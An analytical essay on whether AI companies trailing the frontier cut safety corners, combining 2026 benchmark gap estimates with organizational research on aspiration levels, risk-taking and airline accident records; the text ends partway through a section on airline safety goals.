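# Do AI developers behind the frontier take greater safety risks?

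## What does it mean for an AI developer to be behind, and what counts as a safety risk?

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, followed by Meta, Amazon and xAI in the United States and Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. New models appear every few months, and the order can change with each release. The companies largely decide for themselves how long to test a model for dangerous abilities, how strongly to guard it against misuse and when to release it to the public.

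People who worry about competition between AI developers often expect those who are behind to be less careful, because they have more to gain from rushing and less to lose. For example, a developer three months behind the best model on the market could close a third of the gap by skipping a month of safety testing, and it might win back customers and investors who were drifting away. If the model then did harm, a company with few customers and a modest reputation would lose less than the market leader would. But there are also reasons to doubt this argument. Saving a month does little for a company that will still be in fourth place afterwards. The leader also has a reason to rush, because it has a position to defend, sometimes against a rival only weeks behind. And it faces the dangers of a more capable model before anyone else does.

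Testing either argument requires specifying which developers count as behind, which target the developer thinks it has missed, and what kind of risk the claim concerns.

### Measuring the gap

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached by a given date, and the leader is the developer that has reached it. A follower is a developer whose best model is measurably less capable than the leader's on that date. The capability gap is how far the follower trails the leader, measured in benchmark points or months.

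The points come from indexes that combine many tests into one number. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge in its Intelligence Index. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into a single scale so that readers can compare models over time.

Eight points on such a scale mean little to most people, so analysts convert them into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model (one that people can reach only through its developer) first matched or beat the follower's score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337 on the index he used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Kimi came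 out on November 4. It grew by 29 days although the model stayed the same, because a follower that releases nothing falls one day further behind every day. The gap in points changes only when either side releases something better.

Different indexes can disagree about which of two companies is the follower. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored it 61 on its index, five points below Fable 5.1 (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On Epoch AI's index, Astra was ahead, 166 to 164, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the software engineering tests alone, Fable was ahead. The leader varies even more between single tests. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, six models led the nine tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a follower's model by any overall measure, had the best score on one of them.

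Ranking developers by popularity gives another order. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, noted in October that Anthropic led the Intelligence Index while Google led on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Rankings by use and by revenue can also differ, because the strongest models are so expensive to run. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quoted a software executive who said that use of cheaper downloadable models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagships were "too expensive." A company's models could therefore answer the most questions even if the company trailed in both capability and income.

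### Who was ahead in December 2026

Anthropic led narrowly on the broad indexes. The November 17 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 59. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also topped Epoch AI's index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

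Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra ahead of Fable, 19.3% to 16.4%, on a much harder set of professional tasks. Google had been a close third on the earlier list, but its Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth on this one with 10.9%, little more than half of Astra's score. It seems safest to treat Anthropic and OpenAI as sharing the frontier, Google as the nearest follower, and everyone else as further back.

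Most published estimates for developers further back concern models with open weights. A developer releases open weights when it lets anyone download a model's parameters, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. After that, it cannot withdraw the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe.

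Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an overall average for the first months of 2026. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AISI, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, estimate the lag in cybersecurity.

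| Date (2026) | Basis | Lag behind the closed frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 29 | General capability, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July | Cybersecurity: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September | Length of task completed | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| October 16 | Cybersecurity: GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 3 | General capability: Kimi K3.1 Pro, best overall | 93 days | Raschka |
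| December 3 | General capability: Amazon Ergo, best American | 177 days | Raschka |

Open-weight models appear to trail the frontier by more in cybersecurity than they do overall. The cybersecurity gap had been narrowing, though, and AISI had measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

These figures compare models by how they are released, and only indirectly compare companies. They don't capture Google's own lag. Leaders also publish open models that are weaker than their best, so a weaker open model doesn't show that its developer is behind. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open gpt-oss-120b within two days of GPT-5. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150.

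The numbers also depend heavily on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of its index on October 27, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader went from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Among models that people could download, the gap was 26 points. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for the period it covers.

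Two further distortions matter more here because they make careful developers seem further behind than they are. The first comes from safety classifiers, filters that block some requests about subjects such as biology and hacking. Kan and colleagues warn that these lower the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored highest in biology, which they think is probably because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refused more often. The second comes from using release dates to measure progress. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. A company that holds back a finished model for two months of testing will look two months slower than it is. If developers behind the frontier are less careful, simple comparisons of benchmark scores with safety records will therefore understate the difference.

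### Behind whom?

A developer's managers may judge its performance by a standard other than its rank. Organizational researchers use the term "aspiration level" for the level of performance that managers treat as the boundary between success and failure. At least three standards could serve as an AI company's aspiration level.

The obvious developer to measure against is the leader. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, reported in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had overtaken Claude Fable 5 on a web design leaderboard. Udinmwen also reported that Z.ai's chief executive had set a target based on a rival's product, telling Elon Musk that the company's models would reach "Mythos-class", a reference to a line of Anthropic models, before the first quarter of 2027.

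A company can also compare itself with its own past. Anthropic keeps an internal index of how much of its model research its own AI leads, which Benaich reports rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. A third standard is investors' expectations. One AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries, with the remaining 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. If that happened, a company could lead every benchmark and still disappoint investors who had paid for a much larger share.

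Google's standing in the autumn of 2026 depended heavily on which of these marks was used. On October 27 its best model scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and passed Opus. Compared with its own recent past, Google was doing very well. It was also beating at least some outside expectations, since Kan and colleagues admit that their newsletter had earlier that year predicted the decline of Google's AI effort. Yet on their tests it was still "decisively behind" both Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether Google ought to have felt pressure to hurry depends on which comparison its managers cared about, which can't be determined from benchmark scores.

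### What counts as risk

"Risk" is even less precise than "behind". In arguments about AI companies, it can mean a strategic gamble, a decision whose returns to the company are very uncertain. It can also mean reduced safety effort, such as less spending on testing, safeguards, security and disclosure. Or it can mean hazard, the rate at which harm can be expected from a system, given what it can do, how well its safeguards work and who uses it. The claim that followers take greater risks is mainly about safety effort, but most people fear hazard. Who is less careful and who creates more danger are separate questions, because halving the testing of a weak model may endanger nobody, while a very capable model may endanger many people even if its developer is very careful.

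Safety effort is hard to see from outside, so researchers rely a good deal on documents. One kind is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework sets a capability threshold, such as a model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the protections that must be in place before the company releases a model that crosses it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such a policy in December 2025. They ranged from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to much smaller companies such as Magic and Cohere. All twelve policies included measures against misuse after release, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight stated conditions for halting development. California's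 Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Outside organizations grade companies partly on such documents. They are useful evidence, but they consist of a company's own promises and reports, and a company can write a good policy and then give its testers too little time to carry it out.

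A developer can gamble on computing power without taking the other kinds of risk. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates, in figures it labels speculative, that training took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month. Grok 4 scores about 147 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150, which is well within the margin of error. So a developer can use that much computing power and still not take the lead. How well xAI tested Grok 4 is a separate question. But suppose a developer that is behind makes such a bet, tests the model as thoroughly as its last one, and ends up with nothing better than what is already on sale. Its investors lose a lot of money, but its safety effort is unchanged and the public faces no new danger.

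Conversely, a routine release can leave outsiders exposed. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, as it had done with GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release but well below the strongest closed American models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set. The result shows that little would have stopped a malicious user from getting the model's help with such tasks, though it doesn't show how much Z.ai spent on safeguards. Anyone who had downloaded the model could also keep using it whatever Z.ai did next.

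Its successor, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the fixed version reaches users, which gives attackers a short time to work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

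## Do firms that fall short of their goals take more risk?

The best-known reason to expect firms that fall short of their goals to take more risk builds on Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described companies as groups of managers with limited time and information, who leave most of their routines alone until a result disappoints them and then look for something to change. *Disentangling Risk and Change* (Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno, 2014) points out that Cyert and March didn't mention risk in these arguments. Later researchers added the claim that the changes would be risky.

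Researchers have since tested that claim on radio stations, shipyards, mutual funds and many other kinds of company. On average, companies respond slightly more as they fall further short, but in some settings they respond less.

### From a missed target to a risky change

Managers compare their latest result on some measure, such as profit or market share, with their aspiration level. They carry on as before unless the result falls short, in which case they look for a way to close the gap and stop looking once they have closed it. Cyert and March called this problemistic search.

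Managers first look for remedies close to the problem. If a shipyard is losing money, they might press suppliers for lower prices or cut overtime. Cyert and March called this kind of search "simpleminded" because managers reach for quick, modest remedies. If those fail, managers may consider less familiar changes, such as building a new type of ship or a larger dock, which are riskier because their results are harder to predict.

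Managers can take their aspiration level from the company's own past or from its peers. Researchers often model the historical kind as a running average of past results:

A(t) = aA(t−1) + (1 − a)P(t−1)

Here A(t) is this year's aspiration level, A(t−1) is last year's, and P(t−1) is last year's result. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how firmly managers hold on to the old aspiration. For social aspiration levels, researchers often use the average result of other firms in the same year.

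Suppose a is 0.6, and a company aspired to 100 last year but achieved only 80. Its new historical aspiration level is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. If it achieves 88 this year, it is 4 below that level, although it has improved by 8. If its peers average 110, it is also 22 below its social aspiration level. Its managers will therefore see a much more serious problem if they compare the company with its competitors than if they compare it with its own record.

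If the company achieves 88 again the following year, its historical aspiration level drops to 90.4 and the shortfall shrinks from 4 to 2.4, although its performance hasn't improved. How fast this happens depends on a. In *Less Likely to Fail*, a study of Japanese shipbuilders, Audia and Greve (2006) found that a value of 0.1 best fitted the firms' return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital). With that value, the company in the example would have aspired to only 82, and its result of 88 would have exceeded that by 6.

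None of these researchers studied AI developers, so applying their work to AI is inference. The choice between the two comparisons probably matters a great deal for AI developers, because AI models improve so fast that almost any new model beats its developer's last one. A developer that judges itself by its own past will nearly always feel successful, even while it falls further behind its rivals. If it compares itself with the average of its rivals, it may or may not feel behind, and if it compares itself with the leader, it will feel behind until it takes the lead. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies, links these last two comparisons to different motives. Managers who want to know how they are doing look at similar firms, and managers who want to get better look at the top performers.

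### What radio stations did

Cyert and March's idea had little evidence behind it for thirty years, according to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020). In 1993 Henrich Greve, an organizational researcher, realized he could test it with data he had already gathered on American radio stations. The data covered each station's share of listeners and its changes of format, such as a switch from country music to news. A change of format is a visible decision, and the share of listeners gives managers a clear measure of success.

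The main study is Greve's, from 1998. According to Audia and Greve, it found that radio stations were more likely to change format when their performance fell. This held both above and below a station's aspiration level, but the effect was weaker below it. When Greve separated the changes by risk, the effect of performance disappeared for the riskiest ones.

These results support the idea that disappointed managers change things, but give much weaker support to the idea that they gamble. A station that was already failing responded less to a further drop than a successful station did to a drop of the same size. Greve (2003) later drew on wider evidence and similarly concluded that high-performing organizations quickly reduce their rate of change, while low-performing ones raise theirs only slowly. If so, a difference in boldness between successful and struggling companies may come mostly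 from the successful ones becoming more cautious.

### Why would a shortfall make managers gamble?

The usual argument comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a manager must choose between losing $5 million for certain and tossing a coin to lose either $10 million or nothing. The average loss is the same. But if losing $10 million feels less than twice as bad as losing $5 million, the coin toss will seem the better choice. *Unfinished business* (Blettner and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 58% and 92% of people in the original experiments chose in line with the theory.

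Organizational researchers treated a company's aspiration level, or target, as the reference point in prospect theory. A company below its target is then like a person facing a loss, and a gamble that might bring it up to the target looks attractive. The theory also gives losses about twice the weight of gains, so a company exactly on target should turn down an even bet.

Kahneman and Tversky were writing about individuals, so their findings may not apply to companies. A company's decisions usually pass through several layers of managers, and a bad year for the company isn't always a personal loss for the person making the decision. Kacperczyk and colleagues argue that researchers had simply assumed that what holds for a person holds for an organization. They tested this assumption using data from 3,225 American mutual funds between 1980 and 2006. Mutual funds suit this test because researchers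 can measure a portfolio's risk separately from how much the manager has changed it.

Managers whose funds fell behind those of outside competitors made changes, but not necessarily riskier ones. Managers whose funds fell behind others in the same firm took more risk. Kacperczyk et al. think this is because being outdone by colleagues makes managers fear for their jobs. Managers made risky changes most often when their funds were behind others in the same firm but ahead of outside competitors.

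This result weakens the case that AI developers behind the frontier take greater safety risks, since trailing the leader is an outside comparison. If the result carried over, a developer behind its rivals would reorganize or copy what works, and a research group would gamble when it was losing out to another group in the same company. But the result may not carry over, because a fund manager can make a portfolio riskier in an afternoon, while an AI developer's gambles take months and involve many people.

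### When a shortfall looks like a threat

Some researchers expect struggling companies to become more cautious. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that people, groups and organizations respond to threats in similar ways. They take in less information, leave more decisions to a few people at the top, and fall back on what they already know how to do. Amabile and Conti (1999) describe a threat in this theory as a situation in which people expect harm to their vital interests. That surely includes a risk of bankruptcy, though it may not include a missed sales target.

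Staw and colleagues based their argument on a review of earlier research, including laboratory work on stress, and collected no new data. Researchers still have not settled when the effect occurs. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) review the work since then in *Old Habits Die Hard* and ask scholars to clarify which threats make organizations rigid and under what conditions.

In papers from 1987 and 1992, James March and Zur Shapira offered a way to reconcile the two predictions. They argued that managers have two reference points, the aspiration level and the survival point, which is the level of performance at which the company fails. As results get worse, managers take more risk if they are thinking about the aspiration level, because they want to close the gap, but less if they are thinking about the survival point, because a failed gamble could finish the company.

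Audia and Greve built on this idea by proposing that managers focus on either the aspiration level or the survival point, whichever is closer, and that a company's resources determine where the survival point lies. Take the company from the earlier example, which achieved 88 against an aspiration level of 92. If it has large reserves and would fail only at 50, its managers will focus on the aspiration level, 4 points up, and consider a gamble. If it has almost no reserves and would fail at 86, they will focus on the survival point, 2 points down, and avoid a gamble, even though the company has missed its target by the same amount.

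The reserves in this example are a form of slack, meaning money, people, computing power or time beyond what current operations need. Slack makes risk more tolerable because the company can absorb a loss. It also makes risk more feasible, since a company with nothing to spare can't pay for an expensive experiment.

Laboratory evidence supports at least part of the argument. *Aspirations or survival* reports four randomized studies of how what people focus on affects their willingness to take risks. In the first, people focusing on the aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below that level than when they were above it.

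### Large and small shipbuilders

Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies showing that falling short of a goal affected how much risk companies took. Four suggested that these companies took more risk, and two suggested that they took less. Audia and Greve suspected that the studies were mixing companies that could survive a bad bet with companies that couldn't.

They tested this on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. The companies ranged in size from Naikai, with 538 employees at its low point, to Mitsubishi, with 78,104 at its peak. The risky decision was whether to expand the factory. Demand for ships rises and falls sharply, shipyard machinery is too specialized to sell easily, and the companies guaranteed their workers employment for life, so a shipbuilder that expanded at the wrong time was stuck with the cost.

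Large and small firms reacted in opposite ways. The estimates imply that when return on equity fell a further 10 percentage points below a firm's historical aspiration level, the smallest firm would have about 7% less machinery than otherwise, and the largest about 31% more. On a broader measure that also counted buildings and workers, small firms again cut back. When Audia and Greve measured performance by return on equity, large firms expanded on this broader measure too, but when they used return on assets, large firms showed no statistically significant reaction.

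A shortage of cash doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Audia and Greve controlled for each firm's cash flow. The small firms also had good reason to worry about expanding, because when they did, interest payments took up a larger share of the cash they earned from sales. This did not happen at the large firms.

The sample is small and comes from one unusual industry, and even a small shipbuilder had more staff than many software companies. The result is also harder to apply to competition, because the effect appeared only when Audia and Greve compared firms with their own past. Falling behind other shipbuilders had no effect on expansion. They suggest that managers saw their yards as too different for the comparison to mean much. Greve had found strong effects of social comparison in radio, where stations resemble each other more.

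AI developers are probably more like radio stations in this respect. They run the same tests on their models, publish the scores and sell to many of the same customers. Their managers therefore probably pay close attention to rivals' results, though no one has shown this.

### Wanting to take a risk and being able to

March and Shapira's argument concerns what managers want to do. *Motivation and Ability* (Ref, Hu and colleagues, 2024) separates that from what a company can do. It proposes that as a company falls further below its aspiration level, its motivation to take risks keeps rising on average, with a flat stretch in the middle. Its ability to take risks declines, because it has less money and fewer options. Actual risk taking depends on both, so it should peak at a moderate shortfall.

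Several experiments tested the motivation half. In one, described in the supplement to *Motivation and Ability*, 200 people with management experience decided how much of an imaginary company's money to put into a risky project. They put in 24% when the company was slightly short of its target and 36% when it was far short. Whether the company had $180,000 or $900,000 made no difference on its own, but the size of the shortfall had more effect with the larger sum (22% versus 37%) than with the smaller one (26% versus 34%). That fits the shipbuilding result, although this difference in effect was only borderline significant and the group with the smaller sum still took more risk on average.

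People vary a lot around averages like these. In another experiment, 289 people made the same kind of decision for five companies with different shortfalls. The researchers set aside the company closest to failure and sorted people by how their risk-taking changed as the shortfall grew. The most common pattern, at 33%, was to take more risk at first and then less. Another 19% took more and more risk, 15% took less at first and then more, and 8% took less and less. The rest followed none of these patterns. How a company reacts to a shortfall may therefore depend a good deal on who runs it.

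Ref and colleagues used company records for the second half of the argument. They treated entering a new foreign market as the risky decision, and their main estimates use 3,926 observations. The supplement compares industries where a few firms hold most of the market with those where many firms compete. The table shows the estimated chance that a firm enters a new market, with the shortfall measured on the study's own scale.

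| Shortfall | Few large firms | Many competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| 0.22 | 12.3% | 9.2% |
| 0.52 | 18.2% | 4.1% |
| 0.72 | 15.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.92 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

As the shortfall grows, risk taking rises and then falls in both columns, but where a few firms dominate, the peak is about twice as high and comes at a much larger shortfall. The estimates for the deepest shortfalls are imprecise, and neither figure in the last row differs significantly from zero. Ref and colleagues think that firms in concentrated industries can keep taking risks for longer because they have higher profits and less fear of failure.

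It isn't clear which column applies to AI. The frontier is concentrated, which might suggest that developers there would keep taking risks even when they were well behind. But Ref and colleagues also describe concentrated industries as having technology that changes slowly and predictably and competitors that follow settled rules, and AI doesn't fit that description.

Researchers also disagree about how motivation changes as performance falls. Ref and colleagues argue that it keeps rising, whereas *Motivation and Ability?*, by Eggers and Kaul, argues that a company's motivation to pursue radical inventions is strongest when performance is moderately below its aspiration level and weakens if performance falls much further. Both arguments imply that a company in deep trouble will place fewer big bets. If Ref and colleagues are right, its managers still want to gamble but can't afford to. They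 might then take any risk that costs nothing, and an AI developer would actually save money by skipping a round of safety tests. If Eggers and Kaul are right, the managers have less desire to gamble in the first place. The disagreement therefore matters more for AI safety than it did for research on inventions or foreign markets.

Managers can also lose the freedom to act when their firm falls short. *How aspiration and expectation shortfalls drive strategic investments* covers companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from 1992 to 2010. Companies that missed their aspirations invested more in strategic projects, while those that missed expectations invested less. The paper's explanation for the drop is that managers lost power and discretion. If investors expected an AI developer to take the lead and it didn't, they might well restrain its managers.

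### The average across hundreds of studies

Blettner and colleagues combined 205 studies, with about 3.4 million yearly observations of firms. The average correlation between performance below aspirations and firms' responses was −0.076. The negative sign means that firms responded more as performance got worse, as Cyert and March expected. But the effect is very small, accounting for about 0.6% of the variation in firms' responses. Those responses include searching for solutions, research spending and strategic change as well as risk taking, so the figure doesn't measure risk taking alone.

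The effect also differs a lot between settings. Blettner and colleagues estimate that 95% of the true correlations lie between −0.264 and 0.111. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about a fifth are above zero, which means that companies in those settings respond less as their results get worse. Blettner and colleagues also checked whether unpublished studies might have distorted the average and found little sign of it.

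Other meta-analyses also find large differences in results. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) examined 156 studies and found average effects from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the type of comparison, response and company. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), which covers 113 studies, also describes varied and sometimes conflicting results.

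Findings vary partly because researchers count different things as a response. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* reports stronger evidence that companies search for solutions than that they change anything. Audia and Greve describe another study of shipbuilders in which Greve found the same pattern. Low performance led the firms to spend more on research and development but did not affect whether they launched innovations, which was the riskier step. Hahn and Lehman (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, found that the conclusion can also depend on whether risk taking is defined as how readily people take a risk or how much they stake on it.

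Blettner and colleagues found a correlation of −0.166 in studies that took account of chief executives' education or specialist background, against −0.078 in studies that didn't. The larger figure is based on only nine correlations. The comparison is also between studies that measured expertise and studies that did not, rather than between expert and inexpert executives, so it doesn't show that the many AI developers with technical founders would react more strongly to falling short of their goals. Below aspirations, results did not differ significantly between studies that took account of executives' bonuses and share options and studies that didn't.

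The claim about AI also depends on what the leader does, and the research offers even less on that. Across 225 correlations, the average relation between performance above aspirations and companies' responses was 0.011, not significantly different from zero. Blettner and colleagues sorted the studies by whether the correlation was positive or negative, and report that successful companies responded significantly more in one group and significantly less in the other. Sorting the studies this way guaranteed that the groups would differ. Overall, success doesn't seem to make companies reliably cautious or bold.

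### Which AI developers would fit

The table below assigns AI developers to the conditions in this research, based on each developer's position in December 2026 and a rough judgment of its resources. These assignments are inferences, not findings about how the companies behave.

| Condition | What the research suggests | Developers that may fit |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly or moderately behind, with ample resources | The most risk taking | Google |
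| Well behind, with ample resources | Risk taking continues while survival is not in doubt | Amazon, Meta, Alibaba |
| Moderately behind, with smaller resources | Depends on how close managers think failure is | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek |
| Well behind, with few resources | Fewer big bets and more reliance on familiar routines | Cohere, Magic |
| At the frontier | No clear prediction | Anthropic, OpenAI |

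The first row is the most surprising. This research suggests that the company more likely to gamble is a rich one close to the front, whereas people who worry about desperate followers tend to imagine a small one near the back. Google is near enough to the lead for a gamble to succeed, and its other businesses could cover the loss if it failed. Whether its managers felt behind in the autumn of 2026 depended on which comparison they used.

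The choice of comparison could also weaken the prediction for several other developers. Blettner and colleagues mention a second explanation for why some companies don't react to poor results, which is that managers interpret the results in a way that flatters them. AI developers can easily do this because they have dozens of benchmarks to choose from. A company that trails overall can usually find one on which it leads, and its managers may come to believe that it isn't behind.

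The third row is the hardest to judge. A startup that depends on outside investors could run out of money quickly if they lost confidence, which a poor benchmark result might cause. Its aspiration level and its survival point would then be close together, so one manager could see a small shortfall as an opportunity while another saw it as a threat to the firm's survival. A startup with patient backers could behave more like a large company.

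All of these predictions concern strategic gambles. The researchers counted new factories, formats and foreign markets, which cost money and which managers can choose to avoid. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a huge training run or an untried design. Cutting back on safety tests, however, saves money and time, and it resembles the quick, nearby remedies that firms try first in problemistic search. A struggling developer might therefore cancel an expensive training run and also shorten its safety tests. Research on accidents and misconduct is more relevant to the shortened tests than research on shipyards.

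## Do firms that fall short have more accidents and break more rules?

Companies short of money tend to have slightly more accidents than companies with plenty. The evidence on companies that fall short of a goal is less clear. Some companies that only just reach their goals have relatively poor safety records, and some very successful companies break rules too.

Much of the evidence comes from American airlines. They have to disclose their financial results even if they are privately held, and the National Transportation Safety Board keeps detailed records of their accidents. Researchers can compare airlines' financial results with their accidents over many years.

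### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether an airline's profits in one year affected its accidents in the next. An accident meant an event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. Rose measured profit by the operating margin, which is the share of revenue left after operating expenses. The main model was:

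Expected accidents = departures × exp(a − 0.969 × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of the airline's flights, its experience, and how much it flew abroad or in Alaska. If the margin rises by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation in these data), the exponent falls by 0.969 × 0.076, or about 0.074, and accidents fall by about 7%. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

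The estimate is only borderline significant. The link was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average across years. This makes it less likely that the link is due only to bad managers, who might be poor at both making money and preventing accidents.

The link seemed strongest at small airlines (fewer than 75,000 departures a year), which had 2% to 3% fewer accidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin. At the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, profits made no clear difference. But accidents are so rare that the gap between small and large airlines could be due to chance.

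Rose therefore also looked at incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra point of margin reduced reported incidents by 4% to 8% at small airlines, and this time the difference between small and large airlines was clear. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. They may have become more dangerous or more conscientious about reporting. Comparing AI developers by the incidents they disclose is difficult for the same reason.

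Rose suggests that small airlines can vary their safety spending more freely, perhaps because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) watches the largest airlines more closely or because large airlines can borrow more easily. Rose's results fit well with what Audia and Greve found in shipbuilding. When their returns fell, small shipbuilders expanded less and small airlines had more accidents. Both may have been saving money, even though the shipbuilders look cautious and the airlines look reckless.

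Later work mostly agrees with Rose. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more years of data from after the US government stopped controlling fares and routes, and again found that less profitable airlines were less safe. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, used monthly data for the whole industry and found that accidents and incidents rose with fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock market volatility.

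Stamolampros also tried to work out why. Managers might spend less on safety in hard times, or pilots and mechanics might become anxious and make more mistakes. He used health and safety violations as a rough measure of managers' decisions, and employees' online reviews of their employers as a rough measure of staff mood. The results pointed to managers' decisions.

### Close to the target

Peter Madsen, an organizational researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Their 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. The risk of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% that profits were above or below the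 target. Airlines were safest when doing much better or worse than in their own recent past. Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents that the FAA reported and got similar results.

A straight-line model can't detect a pattern like this. Suppose an airline exactly on target has an accident risk of 100, which falls to 93 at 10% above or below the target and to about 86 at 20% above or below. A straight line fitted to all five points would be flat, as if profits had no effect. A line fitted only to airlines below their targets would slope upward, as if profits caused accidents, while one fitted only to airlines above their targets would slope downward. Madsen thinks this is why earlier studies contradicted one another.

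It probably doesn't fully explain Rose's result, though. Rose compared airlines with their own averages and still found fewer accidents after more profitable years. If Madsen's pattern had applied equally above and below those averages, Rose's estimate should have been close to zero. The two studies cover different decades, and Madsen's included almost four times as many airlines, so both findings could be correct for the airlines studied.

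Madsen's explanation is that "people pay a lot of attention to goals," as he told The Daily Universe in *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). For example, an airline that is slightly short of its annual profit target in November might reach it by putting off some maintenance or training until January. An airline that is 30% short couldn't save enough this way, so its managers have less reason to try. Madsen thinks managers take slightly more risk without noticing, rather than consciously deciding to cut spending on safety.

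This explanation assumes that managers know during the year how close they are to the target, that small savings could be enough to reach it, and that managers stop trying once it is out of reach. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because in most versions of aspiration theory a larger shortfall makes managers search harder for a remedy. Airlines far below the target might also have fewer accidents for other reasons, such as closer attention from regulators. Accident and profit records can't show what managers were thinking.

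The effect is also tiny in absolute terms. Madsen told the paper that a passenger could fly every day for about 35,000 years before dying in an accident, or more than 32,000 years if the risk were 7% higher.

If attention to a target is what matters, an AI developer a few weeks from overtaking a rival would be more likely to cut corners than one a year behind. The leader could be just as tempted if its lead were small enough to lose.

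### When safety is also a goal

Airlines have safety goals as well as profit goals. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied what airlines around the world did after an accident that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. One option was to sell planes that seemed less safe and buy a more reliable model. This is expensive because airlines usually sell at a discount and buy at a premium, so one might expect profitable airlines to do it more often.

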